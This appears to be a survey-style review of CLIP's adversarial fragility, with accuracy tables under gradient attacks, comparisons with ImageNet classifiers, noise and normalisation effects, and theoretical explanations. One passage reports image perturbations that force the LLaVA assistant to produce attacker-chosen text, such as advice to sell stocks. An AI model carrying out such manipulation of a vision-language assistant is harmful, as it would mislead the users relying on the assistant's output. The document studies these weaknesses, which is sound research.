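|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
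| STL-10 (everyday objects and animals) | 99.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Oxford Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 93.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PCAM (tissue with or without tumour) | 52.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On the other seven sets, accuracy also fell to 0.0% at both values of ε.

The ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch rows show CLIP's two kinds of robustness side by side. Every column uses the same encoder, class names and source images. CLIP recognises most of the renditions that ImageNet classifiers get wrong, but misclassifies nearly all of them after a change too small to see. High clean accuracy doesn't protect it either, as the STL-10 results show.

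Results on PCAM show how an attack differs from ordinary difficulty. The dataset has two classes, and CLIP scores barely above the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. Under attack, CLIP scores zero, because the attacker starts from each image CLIP classifies correctly and searches for a perturbation that changes the answer.

The team's two versions of PGD maximize different losses. One uses the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can become too small to guide the search when a model is very confident. The other uses the difference between the scores of the correct class and a chosen wrong class, divided by the spread among the highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so extreme confidence does not make its gradient too small to guide the search.

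The weakness also affects systems that use CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe pictures and answer questions about them, both pass the output of the same ViT-L/14 to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues scored the models' captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions. Under perturbations of 2/255, LLaVA's score on one set of photographs fell from 115.5 to 4.0, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 79.7 to 1.5.

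They also tried to make LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With 10,000 steps per picture, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts at 2/255. Images made to fool OpenFlamingo at 4/255 also cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5, although the two systems use different language models. This suggests that the weakness lies in the image encoder they share.

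CLIP's image encoders can fail under attack even when the task involves no class prompts or comparison between images and text. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports results on a task where a model judges which of two images looks more like a third. Four CLIP encoders, including a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, agreed with people more than 80% of the time on unaltered images and about 0% of the time under attack.

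CLIP's text encoder is vulnerable too, though the available tests show a smaller drop in accuracy. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used it to sort news articles by topic and let an attacker change a single character. The accuracy of the ViT-L/14 model's text encoder fell from 74.4% to 44.7%.

### Larger and newer encoders

Larger CLIP models trained on more recent data are still vulnerable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran the same two image attacks on larger models from OpenCLIP. At a perturbation size of 2/255, ImageNet accuracy fell from 77.2% to 0.0% for a ViT-H/14 and from 77.8% to 0.0% for a ViT-g/14.

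Papers from 2026 still use the original CLIP as the undefended baseline, and it still fails. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) describes LLaVA with this encoder as failing almost completely at 8/255. In *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), an attack reduces CLIP's accuracy from 59.69% to 1.15% on ImageNet and from 85.66% to 14.67% on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. A less thorough attack is a more plausible explanation for the 14.67% than partial resistance, because Schlarmann and colleagues reached 0.0% on Caltech101 with a larger CLIP model.

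SigLIP 2, a newer image-text model from Google, does better than CLIP on several sets of difficult images. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) finds the model more robust in nearly all of its tests, including those on "natural adversarial" pictures. These are unusual images, like those in ImageNet-A, rather than images with optimised pixel changes. The result is progress on natural distribution shift, but it does not show whether SigLIP 2 would withstand an attack at 2/255.

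The word "adversarial" can also mislead readers of *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025), which tests 36 models, including SigLIP and SigLIP 2, on random distortions, geometric masks, pasted objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. None of these tests uses a model's gradients to find its worst case. The newer image-text models did well, but the study measures only average performance on altered or unusual pictures.

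### Comparison with ImageNet classifiers

Almost all neural networks fail under adversarial attack unless trained to resist it, so a score of zero does not show that CLIP is more fragile than an ordinary ImageNet classifier. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) directly compares the two using a benchmark called RoZ. It covers the seven natural shifts that OpenAI used, three synthetic ones and eleven attacks, one of which places misleading words on the picture.

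The other ten attacks are of three kinds:

- **White-box attacks** use the gradients of the model under test. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, while the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several small ones, much like PGD.
- **Transfer attacks** compute the perturbation on a different model, here a ResNet-152, and then apply it to the model under test.
- **Black-box attacks** only observe the model's output probabilities. NES, for example, estimates the gradient by trying random changes.

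The team matched CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture and attacked 1,000 ImageNet validation images at ε = 8/255. The results for two architectures are below, along with clean accuracy on the full validation set.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | BIM | BIM, transferred | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 56.2% | 57.9% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.9% | 5.9% | 0.0% | 54.3% | 30.5% |
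| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 78.7% | 22.0% | 2.1% | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 41.0% |

The BIM column is almost no help in judging which kind of model is more fragile, because accuracy cannot distinguish undefended models once they are all near zero. Suppose that CLIP misclassifies a picture after a change of 0.5/255 and an ImageNet classifier does so after a change of 2/255. The second model withstands four times as much, but at 8/255 both get the picture wrong. Effective robustness does not help either, since the logit of zero is minus infinity and there is no baseline to fit.

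A better comparison is the smallest perturbation that fools each model. Wang and colleagues estimated this with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the model by a linear function and moves the image towards the nearest point where the predicted class changes. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the median perturbation for ResNet-50 was 0.0002 for the CLIP version and 0.0020 for the ImageNet version. For ViT-B/32, it was 0.0008 for CLIP and 0.0049 for ImageNet. By this measure, CLIP is six to ten times as fragile. Ordinary image files store pixel values in steps of 0.0039, so saving the picture as one would erase the smallest of these changes.

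The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the medians cover all the images. If images that a model already gets wrong count as needing no perturbation, they lower its median. CLIP's ResNet-50 gets 40% of unperturbed ImageNet images wrong, compared with 24% for the other model.

On ImageNet, the NES attack also succeeds more often against CLIP. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 keeps about 76% of its clean accuracy, while CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps about 51%. For ViT-B/32, the ImageNet-trained model keeps 91% and CLIP's keeps 65%. These figures show how much an attacker can achieve with limited information and a limited number of attempts. They don't measure true robustness, since the white-box attacks had already found perturbations of the same size that make the models misclassify nearly every image.

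The transfer results are harder to interpret. CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps a larger share of its accuracy than the ImageNet version, but the perturbations came from another ResNet, whose errors are probably more like the ImageNet model's than CLIP's.

On CIFAR-10, where the comparison models were ImageNet networks with a new classifier fitted to CIFAR-10, the order partly reverses. Under NES, the ImageNet ResNet-50 scored 1.1% and CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 17.7%, but the ImageNet ViT-B/32 still led CLIP's by 87.3% to 61.1%. A single attack can also be an unreliable test of robustness. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 scored 91.1% under BIM but 0% under DeepFool, so BIM had failed to find perturbations that exist.

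The evidence suggests that CLIP has no advantage over ImageNet classifiers under attack. It also suggests that smaller perturbations often fool CLIP on ImageNet images, though how much smaller depends on the architecture, the dataset and the attack. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that CLIP is markedly less robust, with accuracy 11.8 points lower on average under synthetic shifts and attacks. But their CLIP models were already 14 to 17 points less accurate than the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet images, and the two groups had comparable effective robustness under the common attacks.

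### Noise, blur and artificial styles

Synthetic corruptions lie between these extremes. They reduce CLIP's accuracy without bringing it near zero, and the large advantage it has on renditions disappears. The RoZ results allow a comparison on the same pairs of models:

| Model | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C | Stylized ImageNet | ImageNet-P flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 35.1% | 39.2% | 20.2% | 57.9 |
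| ResNet-50, CLIP | 60.5% | 26.7% | 12.7% | 113.7 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 44.7% | 50.8% | 30.6% | 35.3 |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 69.3% | 40.3% | 17.2% | 74.5 |

CLIP scores lower than ImageNet-trained models on ImageNet-C mostly because its accuracy on clean images is already lower. With a ViT-B/32, CLIP keeps 64% of its clean accuracy and the ImageNet-trained model keeps 65%. The difference is larger with a ResNet-50, where CLIP keeps 45% and the ImageNet-trained model keeps 51%.

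Stylized ImageNet consists of photographs that a computer has repainted in the textures of artworks. CLIP's ViT-B/32 scores 13 points lower than the ImageNet model on these images, although it scores about 25 points higher on ImageNet-R, which contains pictures that people drew, painted or made. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP's training data contained few computer-stylized images.

ImageNet-P gives the clearest sign that CLIP is unusually sensitive to small changes. Each test sequence contains slightly altered copies of one picture, and the flip rate measures how often the model's prediction changes. Alterations such as tilt and brightness change gradually, so the flip rate compares the prediction for each frame with the one for the frame before. In the noise sequences, each frame adds separate noise of the same strength to the clean picture, and the comparison is with the prediction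 for that picture. On a scale where AlexNet scores 100, CLIP's flip rate is about twice that of the matching ImageNet model for all four architectures tested. A wrong prediction counts as stable if it doesn't change, so lower accuracy does not directly raise the rate, but a model that often gives its top classes similar scores will also switch more often.

Results from other comparisons point in the same direction. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) reports that supervised models beat CLIP on most robustness test sets, with ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch as the exceptions. The supervised models had an advantage because they were trained on the same classes used in the tests. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the embeddings of six models from OpenAI and Meta and found that they were generally not robust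 to everyday edits such as JPEG compression and brightness changes.

Scale helps somewhat with such changes. Zimmerli and colleagues measured how often their distortions turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In their fitted trends, this rate fell by 3.2 points for each tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size. Most CLIP models did worse than expected for the amount of data they were trained on, which the team attributes to the poor quality of captioned web data.

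### Gaussian noise and input normalisation

Part of CLIP's weakness to noise has a much simpler cause than its training data. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise, an independent random change to each pixel value. The accuracy of a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned from OpenAI's CLIP on ImageNet labels fell from 85.3% to 67.1%, while that of a ViT-B/16 trained only on labels fell from 85.1% to 74.5%.

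Kim and colleagues traced much of the difference to a step that comes before the network. Vision models normalise each colour channel by subtracting a constant $\mu$ and dividing by another constant $\sigma$. If noise $\eta$ is added to the picture, the network receives

$$
\frac{x+\eta-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{\eta}{\sigma},
$$

so a smaller $\sigma$ enlarges the noise. CLIP's values are about 0.27, 0.26 and 0.28 for the three channels, whereas many label-trained Vision Transformers use 0.5. If the network $f$ can amplify a change in its input by at most a factor $L$, then

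$$
\left\|f\!\left(\tfrac{x+\eta-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-f\!\left(\tfrac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right\|_2 \le \frac{L}{\sigma_{\min}}\|\eta\|_2 .
$$

With the same $L$, CLIP's constants make this limit 0.5/0.2613, or 1.91, times as large. The inequality alone does not prove that CLIP is more sensitive, because smaller constants also scale up the image's pixel values, and a network could learn a smaller $L$ to compensate.

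The team therefore tested the effect by fine-tuning encoders with different constants. These are the accuracies on noisy Oxford Pets pictures:

| ViT-B/16 encoder | CLIP's constants | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 70.2% | 77.3% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 54.0% | 75.6% |
| Trained on ImageNet labels | 88.2% | 89.2% |

Changing the constants substantially improved both CLIP encoders, while a third set, with values of σ even smaller than CLIP's, made both worse. The improvement narrowed the gap between OpenAI's encoder and the label-trained one from 18 points to about 12, so the constants explain only part of the difference. Kim and colleagues also tried replacing parts of CLIP's weights with those of a label-trained model, which helped less than changing the constants, and ruled out an extra normalisation layer in CLIP's architecture as the cause.

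All these encoders had been fine-tuned, so the size of the effect on zero-shot CLIP is uncertain. Kim and colleagues did not test adversarial attacks, but a factor of 1.91 is too small to explain the collapse at 2/255. In RoZ, BIM typically fooled CLIP with changes of about 0.001 on the 0-to-1 scale. Even if better constants doubled that figure, it would be only about a quarter of 2/255.

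## Why good accuracy on new images leaves worst-case errors nearby

CLIP can score 87.9% on renditions but 0.0% on the same renditions under attack because the first score averages over images that people made, while the second depends on the worst image within distance ε of each one. Almost none of those nearby images would turn up in a test set.

### One new distribution and many nearby ones

Let $A(Q)$ be a model's average accuracy on images from a source $Q$, such as sketches. Let $A_\varepsilon(P)$ be the share of images from a source $P$, such as photographs, for which the model is right at every point within $\varepsilon$ of the image.

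$A_\varepsilon(P)$ also describes accuracy under distribution shift, but for a whole family of shifts at once. Suppose someone may move every image in $P$ by at most ε, keeping its label. Each way of doing this produces a new distribution $P'$. If $B_\varepsilon(P)$ is the set of all such distributions, then

$$
A_\varepsilon(P)=\min_{P'\in B_\varepsilon(P)}A(P').
$$

Moving each image to the worst point in its ball gives a distribution in $B_\varepsilon(P)$ on which accuracy is exactly $A_\varepsilon(P)$, so the minimum accuracy over $B_\varepsilon(P)$ is at most $A_\varepsilon(P)$. It is also at least $A_\varepsilon(P)$, because every image in any $P'$ in $B_\varepsilon(P)$ lies in the ball around some original image, and the model does at least as well on it as at the worst point in that ball.

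*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves this for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) gives the same equivalence in terms of the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which is the furthest any image has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

A sketch differs from a photograph by far more than a small adversarial perturbation. Where a photograph has a mid-grey value of 128 and a sketch has white paper at 255, the difference is 127 steps, while an attack at 2/255 can change the value by at most two. High robust accuracy on photographs therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy on sketches, because a classifier could be right on every image within that limit of a photograph and still guess on every sketch. High accuracy on both doesn't guarantee robustness either, because a classifier could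 label every photograph and sketch correctly and still be wrong on some image very close to each of them.

The guarantee carries over when the new distribution lies inside the ball. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) applies it to training images that someone has secretly altered by at most ε. Each original image is within ε of its altered version, so a model's worst-case error within ε of the altered images is an upper limit on its ordinary error on the originals.

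The adversarial test also covers far more images. ImageNet-Sketch tests a model on 50,000 images. With whole-number pixel values, the ball of radius 2/255 around a single picture can contain $5^{150{,}528}$ images, a number with more than 105,000 digits. If a model got one in a billion of them wrong, a random sample would almost never include an error, but the picture would still count as a failure in $A_\varepsilon(P)$.

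### A linear example

This shows that nearby errors are possible, but not why they should be common. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a linear classifier with many inputs is enough to produce such errors. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value in an image $x$ by a weight in $w$ and adds the results to get a score, $w\cdot x$. It might answer "cat" if the score is above some cut-off. Adding a perturbation $\eta$ to the image changes the score by $w\cdot\eta$.

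First let a coin toss decide whether each pixel value goes up or down by ε. The contributions have random signs and mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and variance $\varepsilon^2\sum_i w_i^2$, so its typical size is

$$
\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2}=\varepsilon\|w\|_2 .
$$

An attacker instead raises every value whose weight is positive and lowers every value whose weight is negative. Each contribution is now positive, and the total is

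$$
\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |w_i|=\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .
$$

Suppose that the $d$ weights come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The average of $|w_i|$ is then $s\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so $\|w\|_1\approx ds\sqrt{2/\pi}$, while $\|w\|_2\approx s\sqrt{d}$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$
\frac{\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}} .
$$

The ratio grows with the size of the picture:

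| Picture size | Inputs $d$ | Worst change ÷ typical random change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 44 |
| 224 × 224 (most CLIP models) | 150,528 | 310 |
| 336 × 336 (the largest OpenAI model) | 338,688 | 464 |

To see how a factor of 310 affects a decision, let $s=1/\sqrt{d}$ and let pixel values run from 0 to 1, typically 0.25 from their mean. The scores of different pictures then vary by about 0.25. If every pixel value changes by ε = 2/255, random changes shift a score by about 0.008, or 3% of that variation, while the worst change shifts it by about 2.4, or ten times the variation.

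The choice of $s$ follows the usual way of initializing a network's weights, and it corrects part of the original argument. Goodfellow and colleagues held the average weight fixed and concluded that the worst change grows in proportion to $d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that weights normally shrink as the number of inputs rises, so the worst change grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$.

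Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also extended the result to deep networks. For a small enough ε, an attack raises the loss by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\|_1$, the sum of the absolute sensitivities of the loss to each pixel value, multiplied by ε. They proved that before training this sum grows as $\sqrt{d}$ in nearly all common feedforward architectures. In their experiments the growth persisted after ordinary and adversarial training, and weakened only when they penalised large gradients more strongly.

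An attacker does not need control over every pixel. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, picked $m$ random directions in the $d$-dimensional space of images and searched for the smallest adversarial perturbation that used only those. They predicted that it would be about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the smallest unrestricted perturbation. For ImageNet pictures, this factor is nearly 400 with a single random direction but only 10 with 1% of the directions. The lengths measured on two ImageNet networks were within 4% of the prediction on average, with $m$ as low as 1% of $d$.

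### What the linear example omits

CLIP's image encoder is not linear in the pixels. The result from Fawzi and colleagues does not require it to be, as long as the boundary between two classes curves very little, and the boundaries they plotted looked nearly flat. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise linear networks and found more changes of piece in the direction of an FGSM attack than in a random direction. The original and adversarial images lay on different pieces, contrary to the assumption behind the linear explanation. The two findings are compatible because a network's output can change slope many times along the path to a nearly flat boundary.

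A single linear approximation also fails to describe CLIP's encoder over the whole perturbation ball. In the RoZ benchmark, attacks with several small steps lowered CLIP's accuracy further than attacks with one large step. If the encoder were linear over the whole ball, the large step would already have been the best possible attack.

The factor of 310 also depends on the weights being spread over all the inputs. If a classifier used only 100 pixel values and weighted them equally, the worst change would be just 10 times the typical random one. The example does not explain why training would leave a model sensitive to so many pixels at once, or how far a typical image lies from the boundary. The linear account is therefore consistent with CLIP's collapse but does not predict it.

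Some theorists have tried to derive vulnerability from high dimension alone, with no assumption about the classifier's weights. A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues is a good example. It treats images as points in the unit cube and covers any class to which the classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume. If $U$ is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube, then the probability that such an image is misclassified, or becomes so after a change of Euclidean length at most $r$, is at least

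$$
1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi r^2}}{2\pi r}.
$$

For images distributed evenly over the cube, $U=1$, and a change of length 1 is enough for at least 99.3% of them. Spread equally over 150,528 values, that length changes each value by about 0.66/255.

Photographs are far from evenly spread across the space of possible images. If the images of a class used only half the range of each pixel value, $U$ would be at least $2^{150{,}528}$, and the bound would fall far below zero and guarantee nothing. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption of even spread by shrinking high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes, which changes the dimension but not the content. As resolution rose, the images of each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space, contrary to what such theorems require.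 Yet attacks still became easier with resolution across a range of architectures. Forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong answer, and the difference shrank as pictures got larger.

High input dimension is therefore associated with adversarial vulnerability even where the theorems do not apply. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether this is due to geometry and the distribution of images or to the design of neural networks.

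### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, propose that the important dimension is neither the number of pixels nor that of the data. They study a network's perceptual manifold for a concept, the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to it. For an ordinary classifier that gives an input $x$ of $D$ pixel values the probability $p(c\mid x)$ of belonging to class $c$, the set is

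$$
\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>p_0\},
$$

usually with $p_0=0.9$. The set for "cat" includes photographs of cats, but also any pattern of static that the network labels "cat" with enough confidence.

CLIP gives a similarity to a text rather than a fixed set of class probabilities, so Salvatore and colleagues use a similarity threshold instead. With $\phi$ and $\psi$ as the image and text encoders, CLIP's perceptual manifold for a text $t$ is

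$$
\{x\in[0,1]^D : \cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))\ge 0.6\}.
$$

Nobody can list such a set, so the team sampled it with a search much like PGD but without the ε limit. Each search produces one sample. It starts from a noise image whose pixel values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, then raises the class probability, or the similarity to the text, step by step until the image passes the threshold.

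The team measured dimension mainly with the participation ratio. They computed the covariance matrix of the samples, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ are the variances of the samples along $D$ perpendicular directions, and then took

$$
d_{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.
$$

The ratio measures how many directions the samples vary substantially in. It is 3 for variances of 1, 1 and 1, and 2 for variances of 1, 1 and 0. It is about 1.4 for variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1, because two of the directions contribute little. It reaches its maximum, $D$, when the variance is equal in every direction.

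The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread over the $D$ directions. The usual mathematical dimension would not distinguish the networks, because it would be $D$ for all of them. If an image's confidence is above the threshold, a small enough change to any pixel keeps it above, so the set of such images extends at least slightly in every direction.

| Model | Pixel values $D$ | Perceptual manifold | Natural images of a class |
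|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, trained on CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| CLIP, restricted to 32 × 32 inputs | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10 to 11 |
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, full input size | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

For the smaller CLIP test, Salvatore and colleagues used the prompts "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a truck". For the full-size test, they used prompts naming scenes, such as "a photo of a bedroom", and compared the samples with real photographs of those scenes. The estimates for CLIP were still rising at a million samples, so they are lower bounds.

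A second measure gave a smaller but still large difference. It estimates dimension from how much further away each sample's second-nearest neighbour is than its nearest. By this method, the full-size CLIP sets have at least 3,450 dimensions and natural images have about 45.

All the CLIP samples looked like noise to a person. As a control, the team also used a prompt made of random letters, for which no natural images exist. Its dimension was statistically indistinguishable from that of the meaningful prompts, and its samples looked the same as theirs.

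CLIP matches each text to vastly more images than a person would. Salvatore and colleagues call this difference between CLIP's sets of matching images and human concepts "exponential misalignment", because a set's volume typically grows exponentially with its dimension.

### From dimension to distance

A set that extends in nearly every direction should be close to any given image, including images of other things. Salvatore and colleagues formalize this with a toy model in which the perceptual manifold is a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid at a random position in the $D$-dimensional cube.

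Take two random points in the cube. Each coordinate has variance 1/12, so the squared difference between the two points averages 1/6 per coordinate, and their squared distance averages $D/6$. Now replace one point by a flat surface that passes through it and extends as far as necessary in $d$ directions. Sliding along the surface removes the difference in those directions, and only the other $D-d$ remain. The expected squared distance is

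$$
\frac{D-d}{6}.
$$

With $D=3{,}072$, this gives a squared distance of about 510 for a surface of 10 dimensions and 2 for one of 3,060. Real sets have limited extent, so the distance falls less. When the team simulated ellipsoids of roughly the same volume as an undefended network's perceptual manifold, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

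A squared distance of 50 is small compared with the distance between random images, but large compared with how far an attack moves an image. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves an image by a squared distance of 3.0. In unsquared distance, the simulated ellipsoids are about four times as far away as such an attack can reach. The toy model shows that higher dimension brings a set closer, but not that it comes close enough for an imperceptible perturbation to reach.

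Measurements on trained networks support the argument better. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, the squared distance from a noise image to the point where the search ended ranged from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to nearly zero for the highest. Since attacks start from pictures, not noise, the team repeated the test for the "truck" class with natural images of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter than those from noise but followed a very similar pattern.

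If the argument is right, networks with lower-dimensional sets should also resist attacks better. Across 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, robust accuracy rose as dimension fell. The average participation ratio dropped from about 3,060 for an undefended network to about 250 for the most robust ones, although none of the models had been trained to reduce it. ImageNet classifiers showed the same trend. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the classes with the lowest dimensions produced recognisable samples, including a deer (dimension 80) and a dog (dimension 133).

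However, the relationship is loose. Another network resists attacks on 43% of images, yet the set for its "frog" class has a participation ratio of 3,016, barely less than in a network with no resistance. Something other than this measure of dimension must account for much of the improvement.

### How well the argument applies to CLIP

The 0.6 threshold is far above the similarities CLIP normally produces. According to Salvatore and colleagues, natural images reach only about 0.3 for a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat", and white noise reaches about 0.25. They chose a strict threshold to exclude images that match a text no better than noise does. As a result, ordinary photographs of cats fall outside what they define as CLIP's perceptual manifold for "cat".

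The strict threshold makes it safer to conclude that noise-like images can pass, because any lower threshold would admit all the same images and more. CLIP would also classify these images with great confidence. At a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.6 to one class and 0.25 to another give odds of $e^{35}$ to 1, compared with $e^{5}$, or about 148 to 1, for a photograph with similarities of 0.3 and 0.25. But the measurement does not describe the part of image space where CLIP usually makes its decisions. There, the predicted class depends on small differences between several similarities near 0.3, so crossing a boundary takes a much smaller change than reaching 0.6.

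A more serious difficulty is that the search starts from uniform noise, which varies equally in every direction and so already has the maximum participation ratio, $D$. If the search moves each noise image only slightly, the samples will keep nearly all of that variation whatever the target. At CLIP's input size, the squared distance between two noise images averages about 25,000, whereas changing every value in an image by 2/255 moves it a squared distance of only 9.3. Reaching a similarity of 0.6 may take a larger change, but even a much longer search could leave the samples almost as varied as they were at the start.

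The result for the random-letters prompt fits this explanation as well as the one Salvatore and colleagues prefer. Equal dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom" and for nonsense may mean that both sets of images fill most of the space, or that both measurements mainly reflect the starting noise. The result still implies that images matching almost any text lie near almost any noise image. But that is very close to the vulnerability the dimension is supposed to explain, so the participation ratio is not fully independent evidence of the vulnerability's cause.

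A different search through the same kind of model finds different images. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) also used gradient ascent to raise CLIP's similarity between an image and a text, but they built the image as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 × 1 to 224 × 224 and adjusted them all together. They also shifted the image and added noise at each step, so that only patterns that survived these changes would score well. This produced recognisable volcanoes, street scenes and portraits without any training to generate images. They usually combined three CLIP models, including OpenAI's ViT-B/32, but found that one was enough.

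The set of images that match a text therefore contains both natural-looking pictures and noise. Gradient ascent on separate pixels finds the noise, presumably because there is much more of it nearby. The figure of 135,000 describes the images this search finds, and a sample from the multi-resolution search would probably vary in far fewer directions.

The correlation between dimension and robust accuracy comes entirely from classifiers trained on fixed labels. Salvatore and colleagues measured only undefended CLIP models, so their results cannot show whether a more robust CLIP has a smaller perceptual manifold. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) provides some indirect evidence. Ganz and Elad briefly trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 to resist perturbations averaging about 1/255 per pixel value. Gradient ascent on the model's similarity to a text then produced recognisable pictures, which it did not do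 with the original CLIP. Samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers were also recognisable, but Ganz and Elad did not measure dimension.

### Why CLIP can still recognise sketches

A test set of sketches contains only images that people draw, and accuracy depends only on how CLIP classifies those images. The images that CLIP labels "sofa" can include a vast number of noise patterns, and some can be very close to every drawing of a dog. Accuracy on those drawings is still 100% as long as CLIP labels each of them "dog".

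A simplified classifier shows how this can happen. Split each image into $u$, its part along the directions in which natural images vary, and $v$, its part along all the others. Let the score be

$$
a\cdot u+b\cdot v .
$$

If $v$ is close to zero for both photographs and sketches, the weights in $a$ determine accuracy on both. The weights in $b$ can be large without causing errors on either test set, and training on natural images does almost nothing to reduce them. But an attacker can change $v$, and when the weights in $b$ are large, a small change can cause an error.

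*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that training can produce this situation in networks with one hidden layer. The training images lie in a linear subspace of dimension $d-\ell$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\ell$ the number of unused directions. Each training step changes a neuron's weights by a weighted sum of the training images, which have no component in the unused directions. The weights in those directions therefore keep their random starting values, however long training continues.

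With enough unused directions, these leftover weights make the network vulnerable. Let $N(x_0)$ be the size of the network's output for an image, $m$ the number of hidden neurons and $k$ the number of active neurons that push towards the other class. With high probability, a perturbation $z$ entirely within the unused directions reverses the answer, and its length satisfies

$$
\|z\|\le 8\sqrt{2}\,N(x_0)\,\frac{m}{k}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}} .
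$$

If the output is 1, a quarter of the neurons are active against it and 90% of the directions are unused, the limit on the perturbation's length is about 48. This limit stays the same as the image grows, while the length of an image with values around 1 grows as $\sqrt{d}$ and is 388 at CLIP's input size. A perturbation of length 48 would still be visible at that size, so the theorem explains why larger images need relatively smaller perturbations, but not the collapse at 2/255. Melamed and colleagues also found that the same perturbation works on many images, and that smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights makes the network more robust.

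*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) objects that this weakness disappears if training converges. Melamed and colleagues' analysis suggests why this may not help in practice. Once the network classifies the training images confidently, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that learning effectively stops, and the leftover weights remain.

Real images vary in more directions than a participation ratio of 10 or 20 suggests, and they do not lie in a flat subspace. For all CIFAR-10 classes together, Melamed and colleagues needed 98 of the 3,072 directions to account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. The remaining directions carry little variance but may still help with classification. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016), as summarised by Salvatore and colleagues, offers a related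 explanation. A class boundary can tilt so that it passes close to the data along directions in which natural images vary little. Some adversarial changes do resemble natural variation, so unused directions cannot be the whole explanation. Another likely part is non-robust features, which are patterns that help on ordinary images but that small perturbations can reverse.

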